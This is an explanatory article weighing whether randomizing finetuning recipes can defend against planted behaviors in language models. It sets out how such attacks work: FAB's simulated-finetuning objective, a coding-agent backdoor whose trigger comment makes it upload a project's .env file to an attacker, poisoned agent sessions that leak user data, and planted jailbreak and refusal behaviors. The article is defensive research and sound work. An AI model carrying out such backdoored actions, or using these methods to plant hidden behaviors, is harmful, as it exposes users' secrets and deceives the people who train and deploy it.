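# Randomizing the training procedure as a defense against planted behaviors

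## What is planted, who plants it, and what can the defender vary?

Randomizing the training procedure is a proposed defense for people who build on machine-learning models or data that they did not make themselves. Someone who publishes a model or contributes examples to a dataset can cause a *planted behavior*, which is something the model does because an attacker wanted it, without the knowledge of the people who train or use the model. Some of these attacks depend on the attacker guessing how the victim will train. The defense tries to make that guess wrong by changing the optimizer or learning rate, for example, and the victim may choose among several options at random so that outsiders can't know the choice in advance. No large study has tested this defense directly, so the arguments for and against it rely on related evidence.

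### What a training run consists of

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, which number from around a billion in small models to hundreds of billions or more in large ones. *Pretraining* sets the weights by having the model predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Few organizations can afford it. *Finetuning* continues training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions, and most people who finetune start from weights that someone else has published. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts millions of finetuned models, according to *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026). Companies also build on other developers' models. For example, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5,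 according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

Pretraining and finetuning both work by gradient descent. At each step the training program takes some examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which tells for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight grows, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

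$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The *training recipe* is everything that defines such a run except the task. Batch size is the number of examples per step. A schedule changes the learning rate during the run, for instance by lowering it to zero in a straight line or along a cosine curve, sometimes after a warm-up in which the rate rises from zero. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, especially the order of the examples.

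The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above to one batch at a time, often with a running average of past gradients to smooth the path. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with small steady gradients moves about as far as one with large steady gradients. The W stands for weight decay, which separately pulls the weights slightly toward zero. Adafactor also scales its steps by past squared gradients, but saves memory by keeping averages for the rows and columns of each weight matrix instead of for each weight.

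The choice of optimizer can greatly change how far each training step moves a weight. If a weight's gradient holds steady at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.00005, plain SGD moves the weight by 0.0000005 per step and AdamW moves it by about 0.00005, a hundred times as far. Someone who switches from AdamW to SGD without changing the learning rate may end up with a model that has hardly moved.

Full finetuning changes all the weights, while *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, the add-on might be the product of a 2,048-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-2,048 matrix. This leaves 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million and limits how W can change. The last part of the recipe is the algorithm. Supervised finetuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, distillation trains it to match another model's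 probabilities, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning has the model make its own attempts and rewards those that score well.

Nearly all of these settings have public defaults. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists them for a widely used training program: AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00005 that falls linearly without warm-up, eight examples per device, three passes through the data, and seed 42, which also fixes the order of the data unless the user sets a separate seed for it. Hugging Face's *Optimizers and schedulers* calls the default optimizer and schedule "a good starting point for most fine-tuning runs". The defaults are therefore a decent first guess for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings. Gloaguen and colleagues also stayed close to them to make the victims in their experiments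 realistic.

### Three ways to plant a behavior

A *finetuning-activated behavior* is absent from the published model and appears after someone finetunes it, with no secret phrase needed in the prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues produced one with an attack named FAB, which simulates the victim's finetuning while preparing the weights. They tried to make Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, use the word "McDonald" in its answers. Before any further training, the modified model did so in 0.3% of its answers to about 1,500 test prompts. After 2,000 steps of finetuning on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, it did so in 48.3%, and a separate set of five repeat runs averaged 43.6%. A clean version of the model given the same finetuning did so in 0.0%. The attacker controls the weights only until publication, and the victim chooses the finetuning data and every part of the training recipe.

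A *backdoor* is a planted behavior that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Zhan and colleagues planted one that is fully active in the published model and tested whether it survives the developer's later training. The model is a coding agent, which reads files and runs commands on its own. When the agent reads the comment `# |TEST MODE|` in code, it uploads the project's `.env` file, where developers tend to keep passwords and keys, to the attacker's server. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the trigger worked in all 100 test cases before the developer's training. It worked in 20 after 3,000 steps of supervised finetuning on harmless tasks, and again in 20 after a round of reinforcement learning. This attacker controls the published weights and, later, something the agent will read, such as a file in a repository. The attacker knows the type of task and the software around the agent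 but never sees the developer's data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) goes further and treats the later finetuning as something the attacker "neither controls nor can predict". Ordinary finetuning can remove such a backdoor by accident, but not reliably. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the results ranged from complete erasure to full persistence.

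In *data poisoning*, the attacker alters or adds training examples but leaves the starting weights alone, and the victim's own finetuning installs the behavior. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn to use websites and software tools from recorded sessions. They added sessions that pair an innocent-looking trigger on the page with a tool call that sends the user's details to an outside server. A small number of these sessions produced agents that leaked confidential information with a success rate above 80%. The attacker controls a fraction of the data and needs to know which actions the agent's software will accept, but does not need the weights, the seed or any details of the run. In one variant, the attacker doctors a web page to mislead the stronger "teacher" agent that records the sessions, so the bad examples (200 out of about 4,000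 in one setup) enter the training data without the attacker touching the dataset. The defender controls the starting model, the rest of the data and the recipe.

Some of these terms overlap. "Backdoor" describes when a behavior appears and "data poisoning" describes how it got in, so Boisvert and colleagues' agents have a backdoor that came from poisoned data. Finetuning can also switch on a backdoor. In another experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, a model finetuned on programming exercises put "McDonald" into 68.1% of its answers when the prompt contained the word "sudo" and into 0.1% when it did not. Before finetuning, the keyword had no effect. The defense depends on how the victim's own training affects the behavior.

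| | Finetuning-activated behavior | Backdoor that survives finetuning | Behavior from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Weights, until publication | Weights, until publication; later, some of the input | Some finetuning examples; later, some of the input |
| Defender controls | Finetuning data and recipe | Finetuning data and recipe | Starting weights, remaining data, recipe |
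| State before the defender trains | Dormant | Active when the trigger appears | Absent |
| A different recipe would have to | Avoid waking it | Erase it | Avoid learning it |

In all of these cases the defender runs the training, which the defense requires. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes attackers who publish a poisoned adapter, which is a case of published weights, and attackers who upload data to a commercial finetuning service. The uploader is a customer, so the operator of the service can still vary the recipe. If the operator is the attacker, the victim cannot vary the recipe and the defense is unavailable.

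One would expect a change of recipe to do most against attacks that contain a guess about the recipe. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write data poisoning as an optimization problem on two levels. The outer level searches for the poisoned examples that best serve the attacker, and the inner level is the victim's training run:

$$\min_{X_p}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacker}}(\theta') \quad \text{where } \theta' \text{ results from training on } X_p \cup X_{\text{clean}}$$

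An attacker who tries to solve this problem directly has to choose a specific training recipe for the inner level, and that choice is a guess about the recipe the defender will use. FAB includes the same kind of simulated training run, but its attacker publishes weights instead of poisoned examples. The poisoned sessions of Boisvert and colleagues don't require such a guess, because they show a trigger next to a bad action, and any recipe that teaches the agent to imitate the sessions will tend to teach it the bad ones too.

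### The defense, stated exactly

Let C be a set of recipes and p(c) the probability that the defender picks recipe c from it. The attacker has to settle on an attack a, meaning the weights to publish or the examples to contribute, before the draw. Write ASR(a, c) for the *attack success rate* after the defender has trained with recipe c: the share of test prompts on which the planted behavior appears. For a backdoor the test prompts contain the trigger; for the plain "McDonald" behavior they are ordinary prompts. The quantity of interest is the average over the draw,

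$$\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}(a,p) = \sum_{c \in C} p(c)\,\mathrm{ASR}(a,c),$$

on the condition that each recipe in C yields a model that is good at its task.

Without that condition the problem is trivial, because a learning rate of zero would defeat every finetuning-activated behavior by leaving the model unchanged. To check that their victims' recipe taught a model something, Gloaguen and colleagues finetuned a clean Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, rose from 7.9% to 24.0%. A recipe that kept "McDonald" out of the answers but left that score at 7.9% would not count as a defense.

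A calculation by Zhan and colleagues helps to explain why the success rate should depend on the recipe at all. Let the backdoor loss be low when the model is likely to produce the attacker's output on a triggered input. One plain gradient step on harmless data then changes it as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

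G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on the harmless data. Harmless training strengthens the backdoor if the two point in broadly the same direction, which makes their dot product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions. The learning rate scales the effect. A different optimizer steps in a direction other than G_cl, which can change the size of the product and conceivably its sign. The formula holds for only one small step, and both gradients drift over thousands of steps, so it gives a reason to expect some dependence on the training recipe but doesn't predict how much.

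What the attacker knows also matters. An attacker who has prepared only for the default recipe is easier to defend against. An *informed attacker* knows C and p but not the outcome of the draw, and will choose the attack with the highest average. A careful defender therefore judges p by the worst case, which is the highest average that any available attack can achieve. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) sets up the same kind of game for defenders who randomly pick which classifier will handle an input. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) is closer to randomizing training, because its defender randomly chooses how strictly to filter suspicious examples out of the training data.

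### Departing, randomizing and diversifying

People who suggest "varying the recipe" may mean quite different actions. To see how much these differ, suppose there are three recipes: the default, A and B. Suppose also that an attack prepared for any one of them succeeds on 40% of prompts under that recipe and on 2% under each of the others. The attacker has prepared for the default.

*Departing* means switching once from the default recipe to another, say recipe A. The attack's success rate falls from 40% to 2%, and the defender has to find only one good alternative. This works only as long as attackers don't expect A. If A becomes the defender's habit or the new community standard, the next attacker will prepare for it and succeed 40% of the time again. Zhan and colleagues point out that even rare activations can do damage when an attacker can present the trigger repeatedly. At 2% per attempt,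 a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

*Randomizing* means drawing a new recipe for each run. If the three recipes are equally likely, the model misbehaves on an average of (40 + 2 + 2) / 3, or 14.7%, of prompts, whichever recipe the attacker prepared for. Against an attacker who prepared for the default, this is much worse than simply departing from the default, because the draw sometimes picks it. But randomizing remains effective when the attacker learns of it. Moving-target defense in computer security, which *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019) surveys, relies on the same principle. This advantage depends on the example's assumption that no attack does well against every recipe. If the attacker can find one that succeeds on 30% of prompts under all three, randomizing gives 30%. The average is also taken over many runs, so a defender who trains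 a single model still has a one in three chance of getting the one that misbehaves on 40% of prompts.

*Diversifying* means training several models by different recipes and comparing them. In the example, one of three models would advertise hamburgers on 40% of prompts while the other two almost never did. The defender would easily notice this difference and could discard the odd model out. This takes three training runs, and the comparison works only on prompts that bring the behavior out. If the behavior is a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know, all three models may look equally clean.

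## How can ordinary finetuning be made to switch a hidden behavior on?

To plant a behavior that finetuning activates, an attacker has to influence the weights that someone else will later produce by finetuning the published model. One way to do this is to simulate that finetuning before publishing the model. The attacker repeatedly finetunes a copy, measures how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will show the planted behavior more strongly.

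Rehearsal of this kind is a form of *meta-learning*, which simulates a later round of training while training the model, in order to improve the result of that later round. Researchers developed it to produce models that learn new tasks from a few examples, and some now use it to build safeguards against harmful finetuning. *PETA* (2023) used it to plant backdoors that survive finetuning. Its outer level embeds the backdoor, and its inner level simulates a victim who trains a small add-on to the model. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) described classifiers whose backdoor stays dormant until someone finetunes them on clean data, though the input must still contain a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues applied the idea to language models with FAB, first posted in May 2025, and removed the need for a trigger.

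### How FAB prepares a model

FAB adjusts the weights θ to make the following sum small:

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{ml}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))\;+\;\lambda_{\text{noise}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

Here L_adv is a loss that is low when a model tends to give the answers the attacker wants, such as ones that mention McDonald's. The λs are fixed weights on the terms.

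The regularization term, on the left, keeps the published model harmless. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, so the term grows when the published model and a benign model, θ_r, respond differently to a set of clean examples. The meta-learning term is low if the hidden behavior appears at ft(θ), the weights after k steps of simulated finetuning. The noise term is low if the behavior appears after a random change ε, equally strong in every layer, is added to the weights. It takes almost no compute and stands in for the finetuning runs that the attacker didn't simulate.

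To lower the meta-learning term, the attacker needs to know how a change in the published weights would affect the loss after finetuning. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) = J_{\text{ft}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)).$$

J_ft is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how far each finetuned weight would move if each starting weight moved slightly. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10^18 entries. Gloaguen and colleagues follow earlier work on meta-learning and replace the Jacobian with the identity matrix, and so assume that a small change to the starting weights passes through finetuning unchanged. For a single plain gradient step, the exact Jacobian is I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H holds the second derivatives of the finetuning loss. The error is therefore small when η is small, but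 it tends to build up over many steps.

With this shortcut, the attacker computes the gradient of L_adv at the copy's weights and applies it to the original. For example, a model might have a single weight at 0, which simulated finetuning moves to 1 in the copy. If the behavior would be stronger at 1.1, FAB moves the original toward 0.1, on the assumption that the next simulated finetuning will end near 1.1. The regularization term opposes this change if the model already shows the behavior at 0.1.

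Each of the T updates to the published weights requires k simulated steps, so the compute grows as T × k. The attack on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with T = 2,000 and k = 50, used 100,000 simulated steps and took about three and a half hours, compared with a little over one hour for k = 1 and six hours for k = 100.

The function ft encodes the attacker's guess about how the victim will finetune the model. In all the main experiments, the guess was 50 steps of supervised finetuning with AdamW, one example per step, on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. A defender who varies the recipe tries to make this guess wrong, but it was already rough. The victims in the main experiments used the same optimizer and type of training as the simulation, but they trained for 2,000 steps with 32 examples per step, which is 64,000 examples instead of 50, and mostly on other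 kinds of data. FAB worked despite these differences.

### What FAB did to small models

Gloaguen and colleagues planted two other behaviors besides the McDonald's advertising. In the jailbreak attack, the model complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse, and in the refusal attack, it turns down harmless questions with an excuse. They then finetuned each model on Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) or PubMedQA (biomedical questions). The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behavior, with the rate for an unattacked model in brackets.

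| Attack and model | Before finetuning | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
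| Refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not tested |
| Refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not tested |

Ordinary finetuning weakens safeguards by itself, which explains part of the jailbreak numbers, the most alarming-looking results. The unattacked 3-billion-parameter model's jailbreak rate rose from 4.4% to 42.7% after training on harmless programming exercises, so the attack accounts for only about half of the 89.9% in that column. For the advertising attack, nearly all of the effect comes from FAB.

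The results depended heavily on the victim's finetuning data. Alpaca finetuning left the advertising rate near zero in both models. Refusal rose clearly above the unattacked rate only with mathematics data, though it also rose slightly with programming data in Phi-2. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between some datasets and the planted behavior, since straightforward answers to general questions teach the model not to insert advertisements or make excuses. A biomedical or mathematical dataset leaves the behavior intact, and a user who then tests only biomedicine or mathematics may never see it.

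The attack reduces some of the model's abilities. The advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 59.0% to 51.6% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 6.9% to 3.5% on the arithmetic test GSM8K. The jailbreak version of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on the programming test HumanEval, though it gained on ARC. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the overall impact small, which understates some of these drops, but a user would notice them only by comparing the model with its clean original. An attacker can also make a model attractive for a niche use. Another FAB model scored 48% on a Galician-language benchmark, compared with 42% for its unattacked counterpart. It advertised in 1.4% of its answers before finetuning and in 92.3% after finetuning on PubMedQA.

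All the attacked models had at most 3 billion parameters, a limit Gloaguen and colleagues attribute to the compute the simulation requires. In their survey of finetuning security, Li and colleagues also name the small models and the compute required as the attack's main limitations. How well FAB would work on the far larger models behind commercial products is unknown.

Another group, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), adapted FAB to image models in *Poison-then-Hide* and finetuned the whole model on satellite photographs. FAB is meant to hide a behavior until finetuning switches it on, but in their ResNet-50 version the planted trigger worked on 97% of images before finetuning and 22% afterwards. Since their version never hid the behavior, the result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of moving FAB to image models than about the language-model attack. With their own method,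 which also simulates the victim's finetuning, the trigger's success rate on the same task rose from 0.01% before finetuning to 87% afterwards.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Gloaguen and colleagues varied one component at a time in the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B. When the attack simulated one finetuning step, later finetuning on PubMedQA, CodeAlpaca or OpenMathInstruct never brought the advertising rate above 0.8%. With five simulated steps, the highest rate was 3.0%. With 25, the rates were 35.3%, 9.5% and 21.6%, respectively. Going from 50 to 100 steps raised the rate for CodeAlpaca from 12.1% to 20.3% but slightly lowered the rate for PubMedQA. The attack evidently needs more than five simulated steps to have much effect, and beyond 25, more steps bring smaller and less regular gains.

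The attack still worked without the noise term, but its success rate on PubMedQA fell from 40.1% to 11.9%. It failed with the noise term alone, where no rate exceeded 0.2%. The same was true at each of four noise strengths in a separate experiment. So the rehearsal plants the behavior, and the noise makes it appear under a wider range of finetuning runs.

The most surprising result is that the attack does poorly when the attacker simulates finetuning on the dataset the victim uses. When the victim used PubMedQA, simulating on PubMedQA gave 2.1%, compared with 40.1% for simulating on Alpaca. Simulations on the other two specialized datasets also did worst against a victim who used the same data. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the simulated data should be as general as possible, but they don't explain why an exact match does so poorly. Keeping the finetuning data secret therefore doesn't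 protect a defender against FAB.

The attacker needs enough regularization to hide the behavior before finetuning, but too much keeps finetuning from switching it on. In an experiment with refusal in Phi-2, averaged over five attacked models per setting, models trained with the weakest regularization refused 95.8% of questions before any finetuning. A stronger setting reduced this to 5.0%, and finetuning on mathematics then raised it to 83.4%. With the strongest regularization, models refused 10.0% before finetuning and only 22.5% afterwards. The 83.4% is far above the 21.7% in the main results, which suggests that those results understate what a patient attacker could achieve with this behavior.

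### A backdoor that needs finetuning and a trigger

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rehearsal with a conventional backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions and can serve as an image classifier. The model misbehaves only if the victim has finetuned it and the image contains a faint pattern, which shifts each color value by at most 10 out of 255. It then assigns the image to a class of the attacker's choice.

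The attacker starts from the poisoned weights θ_p and simulates k plain gradient steps on substitute data, which leads to weights θ′. The attack then adjusts θ_p and the pattern δ together to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta;\theta',y_t)\;+\;\lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta',y)\;+\;\lambda_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x;\theta_c)\,\|\,P(x;\theta_p)\big)$$

where y_t is the attacker's class, y the correct one and θ_c the clean model's weights. The "lethality" term, at the left, is low if the pattern works after the simulated finetuning. The utility term keeps the finetuned model accurate on normal images, and the stealth term keeps the published model's probabilities close to the clean model's. Unlike FAB, the published method treats θ′ as a differentiable function of θ_p and sends gradients back through the simulated steps, so it doesn't assume that a nudge passes through unchanged.

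Li, Wang and colleagues claim that the attack requires no knowledge of the victim's task. They argue that a concept such as "dog" has a similar internal representation whichever dataset the images come from, and that most people finetune by similar gradient methods, so the models' weights should move in partly predictable ways. They don't measure this predictability directly. In their hardest test, the attacker had only ImageNet, a large general image collection, and the victim finetuned on one of five other datasets. The pattern worked on at most 0.6% of images before finetuning and at least 99.2% afterwards, while accuracy on normal images stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. The success rate of an older backdoor, BadNets, fell from 91% to 4% on one of these datasets. The attack also evaded seven backdoor detectors.

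"No knowledge" should probably be "no data". The target was the first class of each dataset. The victim's model can assign an image only to a class it has, so the attacker presumably needs some idea of the victim's labels.

The victims' recipes varied far more here than the attacker's simulation did. Li, Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a default of LoRA, AdamW, a cosine schedule, a learning rate of 0.0002 and 20 passes through the data:

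| Victim's change | Accuracy on normal images (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 99.5 |
| SGD | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Adam | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| Constant learning rate | 93.5 | 99.6 |
| Learning rate lowered in stages | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 92.0 | 99.2 |
| 50 passes through the data | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| Full finetuning | 89.2 | 96.5 |
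| Training only the bias terms | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| Training only the normalization layers | 92.5 | 99.0 |
| Training only an added prompt | 90.3 | 94.1 |

The attack also scored over 99% on two other sizes of CLIP. The victims learned their task under every recipe, and no single change to the recipe brought the attack below 94%, which counts against randomization as a defense. The attacker had simulated plain gradient steps, so even the default recipe, AdamW with LoRA, was a mismatch.

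The table should be read with caution, however, because the whole sweep seems to come from an easier setting than the one with ImageNet alone. Its default row is identical to the result of a test on the dataset Caltech101, in which the attacker had half of the classes and the victim finetuned on the other half. Backdoors survive finetuning rather easily in that setting. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the simulated finetuning from their attack, the pattern worked on 85.0% of images before the victim's training and still on 94.3% afterwards. The simulated finetuning mostly helped conceal the backdoor. A recipe change would therefore have had to erase an association that lasted even without the simulated finetuning, which is harder than avoiding the activation of a behavior like FAB's.

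It is also unclear how the concealment works. As published, the stealth term compares the two models only on normal images, so nothing in the formula directly stops the pattern from working before finetuning. Yet adding the term cut the pattern's success rate before finetuning from 99.2% of images to 0.3%.

### Does the path matter, or only the distance?

Whether a new finetuning recipe can defeat such attacks depends on what triggers the hidden behavior. The trigger might be the particular direction in which finetuning moves the weights. Or it might be movement in any direction, because the published model behaves well only within a small range of weights and badly all around it. No one has settled this, and most of what follows is inferred from experiments that had other purposes.

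Two results from Gloaguen and colleagues favor the island explanation. Rounding the FAB model's weights to 4 bits each, which people do to save memory, raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8% without any training. Random noise also raised it, to 11.6% at a strength of 1 per layer and 99.1% at a strength of 2. A version prepared without the noise term still reached 94.5% at a strength of 2, so rehearsing finetuning alone was enough to surround the model with bad behavior. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) deliberately exploits this kind of geometry. Its attacker replaces the rehearsed finetuning with random changes that take little compute and resemble rounding the weights, deleting some of them or averaging two models. The behavior then appeared in at least 20% of tests in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behavior and real transformation.

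The effect of the victim's data is evidence against the island explanation. With the same recipe and the same number of steps, the advertising rate in Llama-3.2-1B ended anywhere between almost zero and almost half, depending on the dataset. All of these runs moved the weights, so the direction must have mattered, unless the distances were very different. The failure of FAB's noise-only version is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. That version prepared the model for random movement, and finetuning didn't switch the behavior on. But noise of strength 2 hardly switched it on either (2.5%), so the attack may have planted very little.

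Jin and colleagues give a more formal reason to expect the path to matter. Let d_T be the distance between the victim's weights and the attacker's simulated weights after T steps. If both use plain gradient descent with the same learning rate η, then

$$d_T \le (1+\eta L)^T d_0 + \frac{\rho}{L}\left((1+\eta L)^T - 1\right)$$

where d_0 is the distance at the start, ρ is the largest difference between their gradients at the same weights, and L limits how quickly the victim's gradient changes as the weights move. The planted behavior is certain to appear if it is strong enough in the simulated model to outweigh this distance. The guarantee weakens quickly, though. With ηL = 0.001, the factor in large parentheses is 0.05 after 50 steps and 6.4 after 2,000, about 125 times as large. A victim with another optimizer falls outside the formula altogether. Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that the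 attack fails, and Jin and colleagues stress that they have not established why finetuning reactivates the behavior. In a single run of their own attack, they rehearsed only with mismatched training methods, including SGD and training just the last layer, and it still succeeded 58% of the time. Simulations that were much too short did more damage and cut the success rate to 26%.

The choice of optimizer plausibly affects the direction in which finetuning moves the weights, because AdamW spreads movement more evenly across them than SGD does. An attacker who simulated finetuning only with AdamW would then have checked the model's behavior in one kind of direction, while a victim using SGD would move the weights in another. This is a conjecture about FAB, and the Dormant Backdoor results with SGD show that it can't hold for every attack.

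If only the distance the weights move determines whether finetuning switches the behavior on, a new recipe helps only by moving them less. The defender then has to find a recipe that still teaches the model its task within that smaller distance. If direction matters, a recipe can move the weights just as far and teach the task just as well without switching the behavior on.

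## Does changing the finetuning recipe stop the behavior from appearing?

The most direct evidence about the defense comes from an experiment designed to show how hard the FAB attack is to avoid. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared Llama-3.2-1B to advertise McDonald's after finetuning, then finetuned it as a victim would, changing one part of the training recipe at a time. Their default recipe was full finetuning with AdamW for 2,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.00005 to zero. They ran each recipe five times on each of three datasets. The table gives the average percentage of answers that mentioned McDonald's.

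| Victim's change | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Linear schedule with warm-up | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Cosine schedule with warm-up | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
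| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| SGD | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every change lowered the advertising rate on every dataset. Most of the drops are far too large to be chance, since the five default runs on PubMedQA had a standard deviation of only 3.8 percentage points. An exception is the drop from 12.7% to 10.9% when the victim trained for longer on CodeAlpaca. The effect also depended on the data. Warm-up cut the PubMedQA rate by a little more than half and the CodeAlpaca rate by more than 90%.

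The default recipe is the worst one for the victim in all three columns. One likely reason is that the attack was fitted to it. Gloaguen and colleagues write that FAB depends on carefully chosen parameters, datasets and loss functions, and they presumably chose these while testing against victims who used the default. If so, the table shows how the defense performs when the attacker prepared for one recipe and the victims used others, which is when it should look best.

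The same group also replaced supervised finetuning, the only algorithm FAB had simulated, with two others. In the distillation test, the teacher was a Llama-3.2-1B model and the prompts came from the same three datasets. The attacked model advertised in 8.9% of its answers with PubMedQA, 6.7% with CodeAlpaca and 17.0% with OpenMathInstruct. The last figure has a standard deviation of 14.7 points, so the results must have varied widely across the five runs. All three averages are below those for supervised finetuning, but distillation changed the data as well as the algorithm, because the teacher wrote the answers. If the teacher was a clean model, as seems likely, its probabilities also directly trained the student to give "McDonald" a low probability.

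With DPO, the rate was 12.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The victim trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers that no other experiment used. There was no supervised run on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether DPO weakened the attack. The experiments did not test reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to read these results

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that FAB displays "strong robustness" to the victim's choices, especially the number of steps, LoRA, the learning rate, the schedule and the seed. They don't list the optimizer, though changing it produced some of the largest drops.

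Gloaguen and colleagues have a good case for their reading. Even with Adafactor, 2.5% of answers contain an advertisement, or about 38 in 1,500, while an unattacked model would produce almost none. An attacker who publishes a model also doesn't need to succeed with everyone who downloads it. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the threat serious as long as "a non-negligible number of finetuning attempts trigger the behavior". If most people keep the default settings, the attacker still gets the high success rate on their models and loses little when a few others use Adafactor.

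They attribute much of FAB's robustness to its noise term, which by their calculation multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on average. The benefit varied by recipe. On PubMedQA, the noise more than tripled the rate under the default recipe and under the linear schedule with warm-up. With DPO, it raised the rate from 0.8% to 12.0%. It made little difference with LoRA (7.2% without noise and 8.8% with it) or with the learning rate of 0.00001 (3.9% and 4.8%). With Adafactor the noise helped, but the rate still reached only 2.5%.

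A defender cares more about one particular model than about how many models the attacker compromises in total, and by that measure the same results are much more encouraging. Across the table's 27 combinations of a changed recipe and a dataset, the attack's success rate stayed above 10% in only six, all of which involved 10,000 steps or a schedule with warm-up. It was below 2% in 11. In seven of those it ended between 0.2% and 0.4%, close to the attacked model's 0.3% before any finetuning, so the victim's training had not noticeably activated the behavior. The attack is hard to call robust to the learning rate, because doubling that rate cut its success from 43.6% to 0.6%.

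The advertising is "robust" in the sense that some of it usually remains, but the recipe makes a considerable difference to how often it appears. How much a low rate helps depends on the behavior. An advertisement in one answer out of 40 would harm few users, but one leaked password in 40 attempts could be a disaster. A low rate is also harder to notice. Ten ordinary prompts would almost certainly expose a model that advertises 43.6% of the time, but they would have only about a one in five chance of exposing one that advertises 2.5% of the time.

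### Did the recipe block the attack or fail to train the model?

A low rate in the table could have several causes. The new recipe may have moved the weights in a direction where the behavior doesn't appear, which is what the defender hopes for. It may instead have barely trained the model. Or it may have trained the model so heavily that it overwrote the behavior, possibly along with some useful abilities.

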